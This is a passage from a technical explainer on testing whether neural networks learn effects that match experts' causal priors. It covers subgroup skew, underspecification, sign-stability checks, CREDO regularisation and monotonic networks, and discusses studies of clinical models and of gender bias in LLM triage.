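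Other forms of balancing work less well. Making the subgroups equally large would change nothing here, since each already has 1,000 children. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that equal group sizes do not make the outcome independent of the group. They study weights that do make it independent, using the same formula with the outcome in place of the input. Applied to the soda example, their weights give a pooled difference of +3.1 points. The sign is right, but the size is slightly off because these weights remove the link between age and myopia rather than the link between age and soda.

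Skew is the likely cause if the effect has the expected sign within each subgroup, and if adding the variable and reweighting both return the learned effect to that sign, with a change of about the predicted size, while the shuffled controls do not change it. If the effect stays reversed in the retrained networks, this subgroup explains at most part of the reversal. If reweighting works but adding the variable does not, the network probably uses the variable poorly, or the variable contains errors that the reweighting happened to outweigh.

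For the myopia network, the predicted distortion should be based on the risk gap between subgroups of children with the same refraction and other inputs, because refraction is an input and reveals most of a child's risk. That gap may be small even if one subgroup has far more myopia than another. But the effect of soda with refraction held fixed may be just as small, so a slight distortion could still reverse it.

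### When balancing fails

Balancing removes a distortion only if the tester chooses the right variable to balance. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to recognise whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, in pictures with a strip of red or blue noise that usually matched the answer. The networks were 94% accurate on pictures of the same kind, but 72% accurate when the colour was unrelated to the answer, and only 38% accurate in the worst-affected group. After colour and answer were balanced, accuracy rose to 88% when the colour was unrelated to the answer and to 84% in the worst group. In another version, the position of a green cross was also correlated with the answer. When only the colour was balanced, accuracy was 65% overall and 56% in the worst group.

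The same thing has happened with real medical images. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex than the other. Resampling the data by sex did not help. Other researchers later found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays, and that the model used these objects as signs of disease. When they balanced the test data by these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

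Alloula and colleagues imitated this situation in four datasets and trained 306 models with different ways of dividing the cases into subgroups. Some divisions gave worse results than no correction. So if rebalancing by sex or age fails, that is evidence against only the subgroup used, and another uneven variable may still be responsible.

Balancing by sex has also had different results for different diseases. Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, trained random forests on two heart datasets in which men outnumbered women. They balanced the sexes by generating artificial female patients, each a blend of real ones.

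| Dataset | Measure | Original data | Sex-balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Accuracy | 84.2% | 76.0% |
| Heart failure | Missed cases, women | 36.0% | 85.3% |
| Heart failure | Missed cases, men | 28.5% | 67.4% |
| Coronary disease | Accuracy | 85.7% | 87.7% |
| Coronary disease | Missed cases, women | 24.9% | 4.8% |
| Coronary disease | Missed cases, men | 13.2% | 12.5% |

Straw and colleagues suggest that the two conditions may differ, that mixing patients with conflicting signs of disease can disrupt a model's learning, and that artificial patients add no new information.

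The test data may also explain part of the contrast. After balancing, overall accuracy in both datasets is exactly halfway between the accuracies for men and women, as it would be if half the test patients were women. Since the original data contained far fewer women than men, the test sets probably included artificial ones. If so, the two columns come from different test patients, and some of the artificial women in the test set may closely resemble women in the training set. That would inflate the coronary result in particular.

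Balancing also had little distortion to correct in the heart-failure data, at least of the kind that reverses an effect. Among the patients, 32.4% of the 105 women and 32.0% of the 194 men died. With death rates this close, the unequal numbers of men and women could hardly have distorted the effect of any other input. *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* balanced its data with equal numbers of real men and women, which improved the model's predictions for women but made no notable difference to its overall results.

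## Other causes of disagreement, and agreement that misleads

Uneven subgroups push every network trained on the same data towards the same wrong sign for an input's effect. A network can also get the sign wrong by chance when the data hardly favour one sign over the other. Retraining it may then reverse the sign without changing its accuracy.

### Why a weak input can have either sign

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that predict equally well on held-out data. The procedure selects models only by how well they predict, so which of these it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting weights.

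The problem is worst for weak inputs when another input nearly determines the label, as refraction does in the myopia network. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called the loss. With the usual loss, the derivative of each child's loss with respect to the network's log odds is the predicted probability minus the label. If refraction already puts a myopic child at 0.99, the derivative is only −0.01, compared with −0.5 for a myopic child at 0.50. Children whose labels the network already predicts well from refraction therefore have little influence on the effect it learns for soda.

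Logistic regression shows how much this matters. Measure soda in standard deviations, and suppose it is unrelated to the other inputs. The standard error of its coefficient is then about

1 / √(n × average of p(1 − p))

where p is each child's predicted probability and n is 2,748. If every child were at 50%, the standard error would be 0.038. Now suppose refraction puts 90% of the children at 1% or 99% and leaves the rest at 50%. The average of p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.034, and the standard error rises to 0.104. If the true coefficient is +0.05, the chance of estimating a negative one rises from about 10% to 31%.

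If +0.05 fits the data best, changing the coefficient to −0.05 raises the average loss only from about 0.1197 to 0.1199. If training stops when the loss levels off, the learned coefficient could easily be positive or negative.

Correlation between inputs has a similar effect. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants form clusters that nearly always occur together, so each model used a different variant from each cluster. The models performed about equally well on British people, who had supplied the training data, but their performance varied much more on other groups. A model's performance on British people was only weakly correlated with its performance elsewhere (rank correlation 0.135).

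Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, show the effect on the curves themselves. They simulated 1,000 cases with three inputs, each pair of which had a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was sin((3x₁ + x₂)/5) plus noise, so x₃ had no effect on it. They then fitted four kinds of model, all with an R² of 0.729 and a typical error of 0.354:

| Model | Learned effect of x₃ |
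|---|---|
| Linear regression | Slightly negative |
| Decision tree | None |
| Random forest | Positive |
| Neural network | Changes direction along the range |

The data and random seeds were chosen to make the performance match, so the example shows that such differences can occur but not how often. Similar differences occur in real data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that very different kinds of model predict about equally well on a standard credit dataset but depend on its 23 inputs differently.

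### Measuring how stable a sign is

The tester can find out whether a sign is arbitrary by training the network many more times:

1. Train 100 networks on the same records, changing only the random seed.
2. Train another 100, each on a new sample drawn from the records with replacement.
3. Drop any network that predicts clearly worse than the best, using a margin fixed in advance.
4. For each remaining network, use the direct method to measure the total change in the output across the input's range.
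5. Report the share of networks in which the output rises, the share in which it falls, and the share in which it changes by less than the smallest amount that counts.

| New seeds, same records | Resampled records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed signs | Mixed signs | The sign is arbitrary, and the original network happened to get one of them |
| One sign | Mixed signs | The sign depends on which children were in the study, so more data would help |
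| One sign | One sign | Either the data contain the pattern, or this kind of model always produces it |

D'Amour and colleagues use the same contrast to distinguish two kinds of failure. Identically trained models should all fail in the same way when a misleading pattern in the data is the cause, but they fail in different ways when the cause is underspecification. Mixed signs therefore count against skew as the main explanation for a reversed effect. They also check whether the differences between models are related to accuracy. If the most accurate networks all have the same sign, the margin in step 3 was too wide.

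With 100 networks, a share near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The share describes the training procedure and is not the probability that soda protects the eye.

Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, ran a version of this test on questionnaires from 34,646 adults. They trained a random forest on each of 100 resampled datasets and plotted the middle 95% of the curves. The respondents came through a Brazilian laboratory's Instagram and Facebook pages. If anxious young people are more likely than anxious older people to answer such a survey, all 100 forests will learn that pattern, so a consistent curve is weaker evidence of a real biological or psychological trend than the paper claims.

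Counting how many networks' curves rise and how many fall is more informative than averaging the curves, because rising and falling curves cancel out in an average, as they do when averaging across cases. Heiß and colleagues find that averaging curves across cross-validation runs reduces the variation due to retraining. The average is a more stable estimate of what the training procedure typically learns, but a clinic uses one network, which may be far from typical.

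An average over networks can also hide a good network that gives a different result. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, trained five networks on a simulated problem in which two inputs played identical roles. For one prediction, four networks ranked the same input as more important, and so did the average. The fifth network, the second most accurate, ranked the two the other way round. Laberge and colleagues propose making only statements on which all good models agree. For the sign of an input's effect, this rule is safe but strict, because one differing network among 200 would block any conclusion. It is better to report the share of networks that agree on the sign.

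A confidence band around the average of several models' effect curves can also miss much of the best model's curve. Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, trained up to about 20 models on each of 35 datasets and kept those whose error was within 5% of the best. In six datasets, only the best model qualified. In 15 of the other 29, the band contained the best model's curve over less than 70% of the range. In a dataset on forest fires, where 21 of 22 models qualified, it contained that curve over only 14% of the range.

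They also found that the band contained less of the best curve in datasets where a larger share of models qualified (rank correlation −0.53), and they attribute this to greater disagreement between models. Part of the correlation follows from how they built the band. The band shows the uncertainty of the average, so it tends to narrow as they include more models. With only two models, it stretches from one curve to the other, so it always contains the best one.

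### Checking a mismatch, cheapest explanation first

Heiß and colleagues divide the error in an effect curve into four parts. Estimating the curve introduces a systematic error and a random error that depends on which cases the tester averages over. The other two parts come from the model, which may be wrong on average across retrainings or may vary from one retraining to the next. All four are measured against the association in the data, so a curve with none of these errors can still have the wrong sign for the real-world effect. The checks below cover the estimate first, then the network and the data, and finally the experts.

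1. Recompute the curve by direct averaging. If the direction changes, the fault was in the estimate. This is essential after the Taylor shortcut, which can reverse a sign on a ReLU network.
2. Count the cases near the tested values, and look for combinations of inputs that never occur. If the reversal appears only where cases are scarce, the data are too thin for a verdict.
3. Compare the type of effect. If the prior concerns a total effect and the curve shows a direct one, the tester has estimated the wrong quantity, and the mismatch counts against neither the network nor the experts.
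4. Retrain with new seeds and resampled records. If seeds alone change the sign, the reversal is a peculiarity of one network. If only resampling changes it, there are too few data.
5. Fit logistic regression to the same inputs and labels. If its coefficient clearly has the expected sign, suspect the network, though a real interaction or curve that logistic regression cannot represent is also possible. If the coefficient has the same unexpected sign, the pattern is in the data. If its confidence interval extends well to both sides of zero, the data do not settle the sign.
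6. Test for skew between subgroups. If the expected sign returns within subgroups and after reweighting, the data misled the network.
7. Reconsider the prior. If the reversal has survived every other check and the experts' evidence is weak or comes from a different population, the experts may be wrong. Someone then has to test the new idea on other data, because the records that suggested it cannot also confirm it.

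The fifth check is needed even if retraining always gives the same sign. In the simulation by Biecek and colleagues, the random forest gave x₃ a positive effect, although x₃ truly has none, because each tree considers a random selection of inputs and x₃ often stands in for x₁. The uncertainty bands of the four models hardly overlapped, so retraining the forest would keep producing this false effect.

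The first check also applies to methods that explain single predictions. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) shows that many of these methods measure an input's contribution relative to a reference value, which some of them set without showing it to the user. As with the ACE baseline, the choice of reference value can change the contribution's sign. In one of the paper's simulations, an input with an average of 2 adds its own value to the outcome. When the input is 1, its contribution is +1 relative to zero but −1 relative to the average, although raising the input always raises the outcome.

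For soda, Jin and colleagues skipped to the sixth check and proposed skew as the explanation. The curve has not yet passed the first check, and it fails the third. The fourth and fifth checks would take minutes on a network this small and could show that there is no stable reversal to explain.

Checking only the mismatches biases the result toward agreement. Suppose a network's effects for ten inputs are weak and have random signs, and five match the experts' expectations. The tester investigates the other five and excludes three of them because of thin data or unstable signs. The score rises from 50% to 71% (five of seven), although the network has learned nothing about any of the ten inputs. Matches should therefore go through the first four checks too. In the myopia network, these include pulse rate and time outdoors, which could agree with expert knowledge by accident, just as soda could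 disagree by accident.

### The right direction, but far too weak

Pias, Afrose and colleagues, in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), tested models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. Most of their tests started from five real records of patients who survived and had healthy vital signs. They overwrote one or more vital signs for all 48 hours with other values, including dangerous ones, and recorded the predicted risk. This applies the direct method to a few healthy patients instead of the whole dataset. They produced 177,507 test cases in this and similar ways, and counted a dangerous case as recognised if the predicted risk reached the model's alert threshold.

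The table shows the share of dangerous cases that three of the models recognised. An LSTM is a neural network for sequences, and the channel-wise version first processes each vital sign separately.

| Model | One dangerous vital sign | Several dangerous vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% |

In many of the failures, the model responded in the right direction but too weakly to trigger an alert. When body temperature fell below 34 °C, the study's cutoff for severe hypothermia, the channel-wise LSTM raised its predicted risk of death to between 0.01 and 0.08, well short of the alert threshold of 0.22. A breast-cancer model responded somewhat to tumour size, but its predicted chance of survival stayed above 0.71, the level below which it raises an alert, in all 12,891 test cases.

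The hypothermia curve would pass a sign test and could correlate highly with the expected shape. Its rise from near zero to 0.08 would also exceed the minimum of three percentage points that seems reasonable for soda. For a model that triggers alarms, the minimum has to be based on the alarm threshold. For example, the written prior could be that the model's output should cross the threshold for at least 90% of patients when their temperature falls below 34 °C.

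The single-sign cases are a harsh test because they keep every other value healthy, whereas a patient whose temperature stays below 34 °C for two days will rarely have normal values for everything else. The test therefore measures a sign's direct effect, while doctors' sense of the danger reflects its total effect. The channel-wise LSTM did much better when several vital signs changed together, which suggests that this mismatch explains part of its low score. The labels are also rough. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the cases, and the researchers labelled the rest from published ranges, counting any lasting dangerous value as a death even though many such patients survive.

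Logistic regression still fails after allowing for both objections. When six vital signs were all dangerously high, it predicted a lower risk than for the healthy patient in every case. Thirteen of the 17 vital signs had negative coefficients, and a straight-line model cannot predict higher risk at both very low and very high values. However, logistic regression gave the most consistent results on a scale of consciousness after brain injury, where lower scores are always worse. On that scale, the channel-wise LSTM gave one patient a risk of 0.01 and another, identical except for a better motor response, 0.58.

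Pias and colleagues found that most values in the training data lie near the middle of the range, so the models were trained on few patients with dangerous values. Generating extra records of patients who died, or giving the existing ones more weight, helped very little, since neither adds real patients with, for example, very slow breathing. A transformer, a newer type of network, responded more strongly to several vital signs but still missed very slow breathing and high fever. The researchers accept that their test cases differ greatly from the training data, but they consider the failures unacceptable because real patients may arrive in these conditions. This is the right standard for a warning system, since its purpose is to catch rare and extreme cases.

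### An effect that fits the statistics and still does harm

A network can learn a true pattern and use it for the wrong decision. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three language models the same description of a patient with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Only the patient's stated gender and age varied. Each model answered each of the seven versions 30 times, for a total of 630 answers. The table shows how often the models sent the patient to an emergency room.

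| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The gap at age 25 is statistically significant in all three models, although the evidence is weaker for Gemini (p = 0.011) than for the others (p < 0.001). The models rated the symptoms as about equally severe for everyone, between 7 and 9 out of 10.

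Wong attributes the gap to the diagnosis. Gemini and Claude diagnosed every 25-year-old woman with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure in the skull with no known cause. The condition is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age, so the models would pass a sign test against the prior that this diagnosis is more likely for a young woman. But the condition can cause permanent loss of sight, and the symptoms need urgent examination whether the cause is this condition or a tumour, so a doctor's appointment is too slow a response.

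The results leave some doubt about this explanation. Claude gave the same diagnosis to 26 of the 30 women aged 38 and still sent all of them to the emergency room, so the diagnosis alone does not lower the urgency. The diagnosis is a proposed mediator between gender and urgency, but Wong varied gender and not the diagnosis. Stating the diagnosis in the prompt while varying gender would show whether any gap in urgency remains.

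The experiment also covers only one set of symptoms and three of the cheaper models, and Wong did not compare the models' answers with doctors' answers. When the models recommended a doctor's appointment for women, they often specified a prompt or urgent one, so the three categories of action may exaggerate the difference in care.

In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested four older language models on many more conditions. They wrote 50 case descriptions across 44 medical specialties in which the patient's sex should not affect the first diagnoses to consider. At a medium randomness setting, the models' lists of five likely diagnoses for the male and female versions contained different conditions in 58% to 78% of comparisons. Some of that difference is probably noise, because the lists overlapped less when the models answered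 more randomly. Comparing two sets of answers for the same sex would show how much of the difference is noise.

The triage results give testers a reason to write a separate prior for each output that affects the patient. In Wong's case, one prior would be that the diagnosis may shift with gender, and another that the advice to go to an emergency room should not.

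## Retraining a network to respect expert knowledge

When a network has learned the wrong effect and nobody can fix the data, its developers can retrain it with a penalty for departing from the experts' prior. Kancheti and colleagues do this with CREDO (causal regularisation with domain priors).

### How CREDO works

The expert's prior becomes a function g, and CREDO compares its slope with the network's. Suppose an expert expects each extra level of soda to raise the probability of myopia by two percentage points. Then g(a) = 0.02a, with a slope of 0.02. Slopes are convenient because the slope of an average curve is the average of the individual slopes:

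d/da E[f(a, other inputs)] = E[∂f/∂xᵢ at (a, other inputs)]

Ordinary training software can calculate the individual slopes. CREDO adds them up into this penalty:

R = (1/n) Σ_j max(0, ‖∇f_j ⊙ M − δg_j‖₁ − ε)

- ∇f_j is a table of the network's slopes for training case j, with a row for each class and a column for each input.
- M is a mask of the same size, with a 1 where the expert has supplied a prior and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by it entry by entry (⊙) removes the slopes that have no prior.
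- δg_j holds the slopes of the priors.
- ‖·‖₁ adds up the sizes of the differences, ignoring their signs.
- ε is the tolerance. A total difference smaller than ε costs nothing.

Training then minimises the usual prediction loss plus λR, where a larger λ makes the prior count for more.

Here is the penalty for three invented children, with a tolerance of one percentage point and a prior on the "myopic" output only.

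| Child | Network's slope, points per soda level | Distance from the prior of +2 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | +1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | +5 | 3 | 2 |

The penalty is the same for child C as for child A, although only child A's slope has the wrong sign. If the expert knows the direction of an effect but not its size, a better penalty applies only to slopes of the wrong sign. Researchers have used such penalties since the 1990s.

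This version of CREDO controls the direct effect, because each slope holds the other inputs at their recorded values. For the natural direct effect, the method calculates the slope with the mediators at their baseline values. For the total effect, it adds the route through each mediator:

total slope = ∂f/∂t + Σ (∂f/∂z × dz/dt)

In the height example, this gives the total effect of +0.3, so a doctor who expects that slope has nothing to correct. If someone uses the same prior in the direct version, CREDO will push the slope from −0.5 towards +0.3 and make a correct network wrong.

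### What it did to real and simulated data

The clearest result comes from SANGIOVESE, a simulated vineyard dataset in which potassium has no direct effect on grape yield. CREDO reduced the error in potassium's controlled direct effect from 0.216 to 0.000, while accuracy fell from 82.95% to 82.60%. Because the true effect is known, we can tell that retraining brought the network closer to it. But deleting the potassium input would also have made its direct effect exactly zero. CREDO is more useful when the prior specifies the shape of an effect or concerns a total effect, since deleting the input can't achieve the same result in those cases.

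On COMPAS, a set of records used to predict reoffending, CREDO shrank the effects of the race inputs and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On the car data, CREDO raised the correlation between the learned and expected curves for displacement from −0.945 to 0.977. Accuracy fell most on Boston house prices, by about 3 points.

Some curves, however, ended up further from the expected ones in Fréchet distance than before. This can happen because the tolerance permits small errors in slope, which accumulate. In the example above, an error of one point per soda level is not penalised, but it adds up to four points between levels 1 and 5. Results on noisy inputs were mixed, unsurprisingly, because a prior that flattens an input's effect reduces the damage from noise in that input, while one that makes the effect steeper increases it.

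A constraint can also improve predictions. *DIM* (2025), which penalises departures from a fitted straight line, reports that modest constraints help when the data are noisy and the signal is weak. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Informed Neural Networks for Regularized Learning in Regression Problems*, combine a penalty like CREDO's with a network whose connections follow a causal graph. An algorithm proposes the graph and experts correct it. On the Boston data, the mean squared error changed as follows:

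| Network | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network with early stopping | 0.117 |
| Graph from the algorithm, uncorrected | 0.187 |
| Graph after experts removed three links and added one | 0.0906 |
| Corrected graph plus priors about slopes | 0.0822 |

The slope priors accounted for only about 8% of the improvement from 0.187 to 0.0822. That 0.008 is not much larger than the standard deviation between test folds, which is about 0.005. Changing the weight on the priors from 16 to 512 also made little difference, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small size of the penalty. The network may have mostly obeyed the priors already. The second row is more striking, because building in a faulty graph was much worse than using no graph.

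### Networks that cannot learn the wrong direction

A monotonic network rules out the violations that a penalty only discourages. Its output never falls (or never rises) as a given input rises, whatever the training data contain. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) traces the basic construction to 1993. Every weight must be zero or positive, and every activation function must be increasing. When an input rises, each weighted sum then stays the same or rises, and so does everything calculated from it. To prevent negative weights, the designer trains unrestricted numbers and uses their squares or absolute values as the weights. If an input should lower the output, the designer reverses that input's sign before feeding it to the network.

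Most priors cover only a few inputs. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a method for this case. The method leaves first-layer weights unrestricted for inputs without a prior and requires all later weights to be positive.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that a network built this way with ReLU units can produce only convex curves, which get steeper or stay straight but never level off after a rise. An ordinary network can make a curve level off by subtracting one unit's output from another's, as in max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), but that requires a negative weight. A fully constrained ReLU network therefore could not learn that each extra employee adds less to a factory's output than the one before. Older designs avoided this problem by using S-shaped units, which are harder to train.

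Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers are enough to approximate any monotonic function if ReLU alternates with its mirror image, min(0, x), which is flat on the right instead of the left. They then remove the restriction on the weights altogether. Their layer calculates

W⁺ × ReLU(x) + W⁻ × ReLU(−x) + b

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. ReLU(−x) falls as x rises, and multiplying it by a negative weight makes it rise again, so the layer is monotonic for any weights.

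On COMPAS, this network was 69.5% accurate, compared with 69.3% for a simple design with positive weights and S-shaped units. The gain was larger on the car data, where the mean squared error fell from 10.31 to 7.34. The comparison includes only methods that guarantee monotonicity, so it doesn't show how much the guarantee reduces accuracy.

Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, put a separate learnable curve on each connection. Each coefficient of the curve equals the previous one plus e^ω, which is positive for any ω, so the curve always rises. The network was 69.6% accurate on COMPAS, and they describe their overall results as competitive, not uniformly better. The benefit was large on artificial data in which the true function always rises. With four inputs, the median squared error was 0.01, compared with 105.12 for the same type of network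 without the constraint. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (November 2026) added a design that combines rising functions by taking maximums and minimums, so the result also rises.

Research on monotonic networks has mostly made them more flexible and easier to train, which doesn't help anyone decide whether the imposed direction is right. In some applications the direction isn't in doubt. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses a monotonic network for the probability that a patient has had an event by a given time, which can't fall as time passes. A prior about soda isn't guaranteed in this way and could be wrong.

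With three or more classes, a rising logit doesn't guarantee a rising probability. Even with two classes, the designer has to constrain the difference between the logits, because an unconstrained logit for "not myopic" could rise faster than the constrained one for "myopic".

### On average, in each case, or everywhere

A domain prior describes an average effect, but CREDO applies its penalty to each training case separately. Suppose soda raises the output by four points per level for half the children and not at all for the rest. The average effect is two points, as the expert expected, but CREDO penalizes the network for every child because each child's effect differs from the prior by two points. This would push the network to treat all the children alike, and real differences, such as those between hyperopic and premyopic children, could disappear.

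Penalising only the average effect would allow such differences, but it would also accept a network in which soda adds 12 points per level for half the children and subtracts 8 for the others. An expert who believes that soda never helps a child's eyes, but harms some children's more than others', needs to constrain the sign of each child's slope, not its exact value.

A penalty also checks slopes only at particular points. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) shows a network whose penalty fell to zero while its curve still went the wrong way between the points checked. This matters for inputs that are either 0 or 1, such as gender or race. The function

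max(0, x − 0.3) − max(0, x − 0.7)

is flat at x = 0 and at x = 1, so a prior of zero effect costs nothing at either value. But the function rises by 0.4 between them. Anyone who trains with a slope penalty should therefore recompute the curve by the direct method afterwards, which compares the two values themselves.

Monotonic networks have no such gaps, and their guarantee extends to cases unlike any in the training data. That makes them the better choice when an effect has the same sign for everybody, but they cannot learn that an input helps one subgroup and harms another.

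### Building in a mistake

CREDO assumes the prior is correct, and the network's accuracy is a poor test of that assumption. In the earlier calculation with logistic regression, reversing the sign of soda's coefficient barely changed the loss, so a penalty could impose either sign without raising the loss much. Expert guidance is most needed for inputs whose effects are hard to determine from the data, but a wrong prior is also hardest to notice for those inputs.

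The car data may contain a mistake of this kind. Raising the correlation for displacement to 0.977 made the direct effect match expert knowledge that is probably about the total effect.

*Adaptive-CaRe* (2026), a method for predicting medical outcomes, doesn't need experts to specify the shape of an input's effect. It estimates from the data which inputs have a causal link to the outcome and penalises the network for relying on the others. According to the paper, in medicine nobody may know in advance whether a causal link exists. But the method depends on the estimated causal graph, and it penalises only the size of an input's contribution, so it can't correct an effect with the wrong sign.

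An imposed effect also changes the effects of other inputs. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) works this out for linear models. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the coefficients of the unpenalised inputs:

β_other = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ(Y − Hβ_penalised)

C is the set of unpenalised inputs and H is the set of penalised ones. The unpenalised inputs are fitted to whatever the penalised ones leave unexplained, so they absorb part of any error.

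In the height example, suppose the doctor forces height's direct slope from −0.5 to +0.3. If the correlation between height and eye length is 0.4, the best-fitting slope for eye length drops from 2 to 1.68, which distorts an effect nobody had objected to. Height's total effect becomes 0.3 + 1.68 × 0.4 = 0.97, more than three times its correct value, and the model no longer explains about 16% of the variation in the original score.

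A correlated input can also defeat a fairness constraint. Suppose a score depends only on race, and another input has a correlation of 0.8 with race. If training forces the direct effect of race to zero, the other input gets a coefficient of 0.8, and 64% of the original gap between the groups remains. A tester who plots only the race curve would see a flat line. Testers therefore need to recompute every input's curve after constrained training, not just the constrained ones.

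Constrained training can still be reasonable. Hospitals deciding which pneumonia patients to admit have good reason to override the apparent protective effect of asthma, because they know how that pattern arose. A rule that race should not affect a loan decision specifies how the network should behave, so the data cannot refute it. The case for constraining the sign of soda's effect is much weaker.

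### Agreement that no longer counts as evidence

Before constrained training, a match between network and expert can support the expert's view a little. Suppose a tester is 60% confident in a prior, and a network trained in the ordinary way would match it 80% of the time if it is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong. After a match, the tester's confidence should rise to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 75%

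If training forces the match, both percentages become 100%, and the confidence stays at 60%. The correlation of 0.977 for displacement shows that CREDO's training worked, but it is not evidence that displacement has the expected effect. A report that lists forced matches alongside ordinary ones will overstate how well the data support the experts.

The change in accuracy caused by the constraint still gives some information about whether the data support the prior. A developer can train one set of networks with the prior, one with its sign reversed and one with no constraint, and compare their accuracy on held-out cases. If the networks with the reversed prior are just as accurate, the data don't show which direction is correct. If the expected sign lowers accuracy much more than the reversed one, the data contain a pattern that contradicts the experts, which may come from a real effect or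 from skew. The loss of 3 points on Boston house prices would be worth examining this way.

The developer can also still test the network against priors kept out of training. If the penalty covers only soda, the network could still learn the right or wrong effect for time outdoors. But the developer has to set these priors aside before training, and inputs strongly correlated with soda are poor choices because the penalty can change their effects too.

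### Testing in a different population

New data are the best remaining test. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes medical researchers choosing predictors for their causal relationship to the outcome, so that models work better in new settings. The same reasoning suggests that a network with the right effect for soda should predict better where the ages of soda drinkers differ from those in the training data.

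The data on 2,000 invented children show that this test is easy to misread. Soda raises the risk of myopia by 4 points at each age, but the network doesn't receive age. The table compares an ordinary network with two others, one forced to predict that soda raises the risk by 4 points and one forced to predict that soda lowers it by 4 points. The scores are the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better.

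| Network | Output for frequent and rare drinkers | Original children | Most frequent drinkers are older | Soda unrelated to age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30%, 50% | 0.230 | 0.278 | 0.254 |
| Forced to rise | 42%, 38% | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| Forced to fall | 38%, 42% | 0.236 | 0.246 | 0.241 |

The network with the correct prior scores worst of the three among the original children, but best in the population where most of the frequent drinkers are older. The network with the wrong prior also beats the ordinary one in that population, because it relies less on soda. The comparison between the two forced networks is unreliable there too, since age now exaggerates soda's effect instead of hiding it. If soda truly lowered the risk by 4 points, the network forced to predict that risk rises with soda would still score better than the other.

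The comparison is fair only where soda is unrelated to age and to anything else that affects the risk. Researchers can get closer to this by measuring age in the new population and reweighting the children, or achieve it by assigning drinks at random. The two forced networks then differ by only 0.0016, so telling them apart with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 4,700 children. Directly comparing myopia between frequent and rare drinkers in that population would take just as many children and wouldn't require a network.
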